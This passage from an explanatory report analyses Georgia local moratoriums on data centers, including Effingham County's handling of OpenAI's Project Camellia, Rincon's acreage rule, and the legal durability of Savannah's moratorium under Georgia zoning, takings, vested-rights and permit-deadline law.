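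Until the county acts, another developer can propose a data center under the same rules that OpenAI used. The conditional-use change would close most of that gap if the commissioners adopted it on 3 December. They could also have passed a short moratorium in November and replaced it in January. Bulloch took a similar approach, starting with a 90-day moratorium and then extending it.

The commissioners said on 17 November that they knew of no other data center projects, according to the Statesboro Herald. This may not reassure residents, because county leaders said in the spring that there were no concrete proposals, when the development authority was negotiating with OpenAI at the time. Brandt Herndon, the authority's chief executive, also said that spring that several data center companies had made inquiries. OpenAI's site takes up only just over half of the industrial park, although warehouses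 occupy some of the rest.

The commission may have new members when it takes up the moratorium again. The Effingham Herald covered contests for three of the commission's five district seats in the November election, and the candidates in District 3 disagreed about the data center. Van Brimmer reported that opponents of Project Camellia also organized a write-in campaign that won almost 1,000 votes.

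### Why a moratorium would not stop Project Camellia

A moratorium on future projects would not apply to OpenAI's campus, which already has an approved site plan. The commissioners could try a broader one that also froze the development plan and the remaining permits. OpenAI would then probably claim a vested right to continue, pointing to the approval and the money it had spent since.

The commissioners would have had a better chance of delaying the project in August, before they approved anything. A moratorium on all data center site plans, including pending ones, could have kept OpenAI's plan off their agenda for months, but neither Helmly nor Smith asked for one. A court might have struck it down, and OpenAI could have returned with the same plan when it expired unless the county had changed the zoning.

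A moratorium also would not cancel OpenAI's agreements on land, taxes and electricity, none of which is with the county commission. Opponents are trying to undo parts of those agreements through the September lawsuit against the development authority.

### Rincon's 200-acre minimum

Rincon, the city nearest the campus, reportedly adopted its own data center rule in March 2026, four months before OpenAI's announcement. The rule limits data centers to contiguous industrial land of at least 200 acres. The details of the vote are unclear, as is whether the rule sets standards for noise or water.

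The rule almost certainly doesn't apply to OpenAI's site. The county commission's review of the site plan indicates that the land is outside Rincon's city limits, although news reports often place the campus "in Rincon." Even if Rincon annexed the land, the rule wouldn't be much of an obstacle, since the campus covers about 1,400 acres of industrial land, seven times the minimum.

Rincon's rule sets a minimum acreage for other developers, nearly the reverse of Statesboro's 50-acre limit on data centers. A small server building on a few acres would be illegal in Rincon, while a 200-acre campus could qualify. At the density OpenAI plans, 200 acres would hold about 460 MW. The city may have wanted more space between the equipment and the nearest homes, but a minimum acreage alone doesn't require a developer to leave that space. If Rincon has no industrial tract large enough, the rule amounts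 to a ban unless the city annexes more land.

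## Whether the moratoriums would withstand a court challenge

Savannah's moratorium would probably survive a lawsuit. It is short and tied to a study, and owners can use their land for almost anything else in the meantime. Bulloch County's would be harder to defend because it is due to last more than 16 months.

The precedents for Savannah's moratorium are weaker than the city suggests in its ordinance. The city cites ten court decisions in the preamble, but two of the most relevant are about billboards and a rock quarry.

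### The zoning power and its procedures

Savannah relies on its zoning power and on home rule, which lets a Georgia city pass ordinances about its own affairs if state law hasn't already dealt with the subject.

The Zoning Procedures Law requires a local government to advertise a zoning hearing in a newspaper 15 to 45 days ahead (Kirk and Ajanaku, *Georgia Supreme Court Hoechstetter v. Pickens County Decision Poses Zoning Process Challenges*). Each side must get at least 10 minutes to speak (*Legal Foundations of Planning and Zoning in GA*, 2017). Savannah's two-minute limit per speaker complies with that rule if each side could have 10 minutes in total.

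Georgia courts require strict compliance with zoning procedures, according to *Dealing With Landfills, Quarries And Other Obnoxious Uses*, so even a small mistake can invalidate an ordinance. Bartow County lost a 1991 case over a proposed quarry because it had skipped a hearing on its own procedures for zoning hearings. *Zoning Cases* explains that if a zoning ordinance is invalid for such a reason, the land is unrestricted and the owner can get a court order forcing approval. A developer therefore has good reason to look for procedural errors first.

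### Does a moratorium need a hearing?

In November 1999 a trial court struck down the sign ordinance of Roswell, a city north of Atlanta. The city council stopped accepting applications for signs larger than 128 square feet or taller than 12 feet until 1 January 2000, while it wrote new rules. A company called Outdoor Systems applied to put up four billboards anyway and sued when the city didn't approve them. The company won in the trial court because the city hadn't followed the notice rules for zoning decisions.

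The Georgia Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *City of Roswell v. Outdoor Systems, Inc.* (2001). The Zoning Procedures Law applies to "final legislative action," and Chief Justice Fletcher reasoned that a halt of about a month was only an interim step. A hearing on the halt would have given people no new rules to comment on, and the council held a hearing on the proposed sign rules that December.

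Savannah cites this decision as authority for a moratorium that preserves the status quo. The decision does support such a moratorium, but Roswell's lasted one month and Savannah's is five times as long. A court had also just struck down Roswell's sign rules, while Savannah's zoning code is still in force and only lacks standards for data centers. Fletcher contrasted Roswell's moratorium with a Minneapolis order that had blocked a building permit for nine years, but didn't specify the limit between one month and nine years.

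Savannah doesn't need this exemption if it gave proper notice of its own hearing. The city states in the ordinance that it did, but gives no publication date. For a hearing on 27 August 2026, the notice had to appear by 12 August, early in the city's public discussions. If the notice came late, the city would have to argue that 155 days is still an interim measure. That argument is reasonable, but the Roswell decision doesn't guarantee it would win.

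The exemption matters more for governments that adopt emergency moratoriums. Newton County's first one lasted about a month and closely resembles the one in the billboard case. According to *Georgia Moratoria*, Roswell itself adopted a 90-day emergency moratorium on data centers in January 2026, which is about three times as long as the one the court upheld.

Two justices disagreed with Fletcher's reasoning, for opposite reasons. Justice Benham agreed with the result but thought the court had added an exemption that isn't in the statute. In his view, zoning means dividing land into districts, so a citywide halt isn't zoning and needs no hearing. That interpretation would help Savannah and Garden City, whose moratoriums cover every district. It might not help Hall County, northeast of Atlanta, whose moratorium covers data centers only on certain kinds of zoned property.

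Justice Carley dissented. He thought the halt was final as far as the old rules were concerned, because it ended an owner's right to pursue a use those rules allowed. No other justice took that view in 2001, but a court might find it more persuasive if a moratorium had lasted more than a year.

### The Monroe County quarry

In 1985 Monroe County had no zoning. Its commissioners adopted a "Moratorium on Commercial Development" that prohibited all new commercial development without their permission and had no end date. Davidson Mineral Properties then applied to open a rock quarry. Opponents came to the hearing, and the commissioners refused the permit, though they had refused only one of the 24 earlier applications.

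In *Davidson Mineral Properties, Inc. v. Monroe County* (1987), the Georgia Supreme Court ruled for the company. Justice Hunt found that the county's resolution wasn't a temporary moratorium, because development could continue whenever the commissioners allowed it. The resolution was void because it gave the commissioners absolute discretion and gave applicants no criteria to meet.

Savannah cites this case to support its list of conditions for an exception, and the city was right to include a list. The public welfare condition is the weak point, because it is vague and the city manager could refuse an applicant on that ground alone. The city could answer that the manager must give written findings and that the applicant can appeal to the council. If a judge struck down the exception process anyway, the ordinance's severability clause is meant to keep the rest in force.

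The city doesn't mention two other parts of the opinion that are less helpful to it. First, the court in Hunt didn't decide whether a county has the power to impose a true temporary moratorium, so the case is not authority for one. Roswell's later victory offsets much of that weakness. Second, the court held that Monroe County couldn't refuse the quarry because of a zoning ordinance it hadn't yet adopted. A developer could argue that Savannah is doing the same thing by turning away projects until it writes new rules. Savannah's best reply is that it is enforcing an ordinance already in effect, whereas Monroe County had only a planned ordinance once the court threw out its resolution.

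Monroe County seems to have been more careful the second time. Its December 2025 data center moratorium had an end date about three months away, and a lawyer from a private firm prepared the resolution.

### The city's evidence

Savannah also claims that its evidence for the moratorium meets the standard in another Georgia Supreme Court case, *DeKalb County v. Townsend Associates* (Undercofler, 1979). The city attached none of this evidence to the agenda. The case was about sewer service for a subdivision of 14 houses. The builder claimed it had bought and developed the land after being assured that sewers would be available by the end of 1974.

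The case concerned sewers for 14 houses, which makes it a poor comparison for a citywide halt on data centers and warehouse conversions. The city should be ready to produce its infrastructure assessments and utility reports in court rather than rely on the case alone. If those documents don't exist, the city could still point to the gaps in its zoning code, which anyone can check. Those gaps would probably be enough to justify a five-month study, though not a permanent ban.

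### Applications filed before a moratorium

A developer who applies before a moratorium starts is in a much better position than one who applies afterwards. Georgia applicants have a vested right to have their applications considered under the law in force when they applied, according to *Vested Rights, Grandfathering, And Moratoria*, which cites a 1994 case, *Banks County v. Chambers of Georgia*. The right to finish a project is harder to obtain because the developer must already have a permit and have spent heavily.

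Savannah's ordinance does not specify which rules will apply to pending applications when the moratorium ends. An applicant could reasonably argue that, because the filing date is preserved, the rules in force on that date apply. The city could answer that developers had 30 days to submit vested rights claims, but it probably can't use its own deadline to take away a right that comes from state law. The issue may never arise in Savannah, which had no large application on file.

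This right makes a gap between a moratorium and new rules risky. If Savannah's moratorium expires on 29 January 2027 without a replacement, a developer could apply on the next working day and claim the right to be judged under the old code, even if the council adopted strict standards a week later. To extend the moratorium before it expires, the city would have to publish notice of a hearing by 14 January. Effingham County took a similar risk in November when its commissioners postponed their moratorium.

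The local government's best defense is that the proposed use was already unlawful before the moratorium. An illegal application gives the developer no rights, and a mistaken assurance from an official shouldn't either. Bulloch County could use this defense if a court accepted its attorney's argument that the old code excluded data centers by not listing them. Effingham's code allowed data centers by right, so the defense would not work there.

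### Taking property without compensation

Governments must pay for private property they take, and a regulation can be so severe that it counts as a taking. An owner in Savannah could argue that the moratorium has destroyed the value of a warehouse usable only as a data center, or has prevented a profitable sale.

According to *Zoning & Land Use in Georgia*, takings claims are hard to win under Georgia law and harder under federal law, where courts have required owners to show that they lost all economically viable use of the property. A Savannah owner who loses the most profitable use of a property for five months bears a real cost but can still use it in other ways.

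Federal precedent also favors short moratoriums. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the US Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month halt on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. However, it suggested that courts should be especially skeptical of moratoriums longer than a year. Savannah's would last well under a year even with its 60-day extension, but Bulloch's will pass the one-year mark in February 2027.

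*Diversified Holdings, LLP v. City of Suwanee* (Grant, 2017), one of the cases Savannah cites on takings, may be more useful as a guide to procedure. It dealt with a zoning dispute over 30 undeveloped acres, not a moratorium. The court held that an owner challenging a local body's decision about an individual property must apply for permission to appeal. A developer who was refused an exception in Savannah and then lost in the trial court would probably face the same requirement.

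### State control of utilities

A developer could also argue that Savannah is interfering with the Georgia Public Service Commission. The moratorium's threshold is in megawatts, and the city's reasons for adopting it include grid reliability.

The weakest challenge is probably the claim that the moratorium regulates electricity supply and is therefore preempted, meaning that state law overrides it. The city uses megawatts to measure the size of a building's operations, and it has other reasons for the moratorium, such as noise and water. The City of Savannah says it avoids the "preemption concerns" in *City of Buford v. Georgia Power Co.* by disclaiming any regulation of electricity supply. That case was between a city and the utility itself, whereas Savannah is restricting a type of customer. The city's defense would be weaker if it denied a data center permit only because it thought Georgia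 Power should serve other customers first.

### A new deadline for permits

Savannah's ordinance doesn't mention *Senate Bill 447*, a Georgia law that took effect eight weeks before the vote. The law gives local governments 45 days to issue or deny a land disturbance permit, which developers need before clearing or grading a site. A government can refuse a permit only for a reason authorized by local, state or federal law. If it misses the deadline, it must refund the fees, and the applicant can ask a court to order it to act.

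A developer could argue that holding an application for 155 days violates this law. Savannah would answer that a moratorium is local law and therefore an authorized reason for refusal. The developer would reply that the statute refers to rules that an application can fail to meet, and that no change to the plans can satisfy a moratorium. The statute doesn't mention moratoriums, so either side could win. The city could reduce the risk by formally denying applications, with written reasons, instead of holding them.

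The argument wouldn't help the largest projects, because the 45-day deadline doesn't apply to developments of regional impact. It may not help with warehouse conversions either, because the bill places the deadlines in the state's soil erosion law and a conversion may involve little digging. However, a law firm's overview, Bisnow Atlanta's *Georgia’s Senate Bill 447*, describes the deadlines as covering building permits too. The overview also notes that the new law doesn't expressly address vested rights.

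### Why extensions and permanent bans are riskier

Governments usually defend a moratorium by saying they need time to write rules. This defense gets less convincing with each extension, especially if the government already has a draft. Clayton County, south of Atlanta, began a 120-day moratorium in September 2025 and extended it to 29 June 2026, a total of almost ten months.

Bulloch County is more vulnerable to a challenge than Savannah because its staff have already drafted two sets of regulations. A developer could argue that the county has finished its study and is now using the moratorium as an informal ban. The county's best answer is that commissioners don't have to accept a staff draft, and that their citizens' group needs time to work on the rules. The public hearing before the December extension would also help the county if a court decided that a moratorium this long needs the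 same procedures as ordinary zoning.

A permanent ban is a final decision, so the full notice and hearing requirements apply. The government also has to justify the ban on its merits, because it can't claim to be only keeping things as they are while it studies the issue. It may have to explain why no site would be suitable, even under strict conditions.

A ban could still survive a challenge, because Georgia courts weigh an owner's loss against the public benefit of the zoning, and industrial land usually has other valuable uses. But strict rules are easier to defend than a ban, because a government can link each one to a specific problem such as noise. Bulloch's chairman had some reason for his legal concerns when he helped defeat the county's proposed ban.

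### Lawsuits over the moratoriums

*Georgia Moratoria* mentions no lawsuits in its 24 entries, which run to April 2026. It is unclear whether any developer has sued over a Georgia data center moratorium since then. In the suits reported on the coast, residents and environmental advocates are trying to undo decisions that favored data centers in Effingham County and Statesboro.

Developers may be reluctant to sue over a short moratorium. Roswell's billboard moratorium ended on 1 January 2000, but the Georgia Supreme Court didn't rule on it until July 2001. Savannah's moratorium could also expire long before a case reached that court, and a developer who sues may later need a permit from the same council. A long series of extensions would make suing more attractive, because waiting would cost developers more.

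### Bills to limit moratoriums

In 2026, Georgia legislators considered *House Bill 1315*, which would have capped local moratoriums at 180 days and prohibited a new zoning moratorium of the same type for a year after the last one expired. Governments would have had to give 30 days' notice before voting. Owners could have sued for lost property value, financing costs and extra taxes if a moratorium lasted more than 180 days. Supporters wanted to end "rolling" pauses, according to Atlanta Realtors' *Georgia House Bill 1315 Seeks to Limit Local Development Moratoria*. The bill's stated purpose was to reduce the cost of housing, but it would have covered data centers too.

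Savannah's 155-day moratorium would have fit under that cap, but a possible extension to 215 days would not. Garden City's six-month moratorium, at 183 days, would have exceeded it by three days. However, the bill's cap on permit moratoriums applied only to commercially or residentially zoned property, so a county could apparently have stopped issuing building permits on industrial land for longer, though it might have had to pay damages.

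The notice requirement might have caused local governments more trouble than the cap, because a month's warning would have given developers time to apply under the old rules and claim the right to be judged by them. Georgia's *Senate Bill 611* was stricter. It would have capped moratoriums at 90 days and required 45 days' notice that included evidence for the moratorium.

Another proposal, the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Substitute to HB 309*, would have exempted a property from a moratorium if the local government had given official written approval for a specific development there, or had issued permits for developing the property that were unrelated to the moratorium. The second exemption could have undermined Savannah's ban on warehouse conversions, since the owner of almost any modern warehouse could cite the permits for the original building.

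None of these bills became law. House Bill 1315 failed, and so did House Bill 1442, a separate bill with similar exemptions, according to the *Preliminary Final Legislative Report* (2026) from ACCG, the association of Georgia's county governments. The Senate tabled House Bill 309 on 31 March, according to BillTrack50's *GA HB309* (2025). Senate Bill 611 went to a committee on 3 March and apparently got no further. Lawmakers did pass House Bill 309's permit deadlines, nearly unchanged, in Senate Bill 447, but left out the moratorium exemptions.

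The failed bills to halt data centers statewide would not have confirmed that cities and counties can adopt their own moratoriums. Supporters of any of these proposals would have to introduce new bills in the session that begins in January 2027, when Savannah's moratorium will still be in force.
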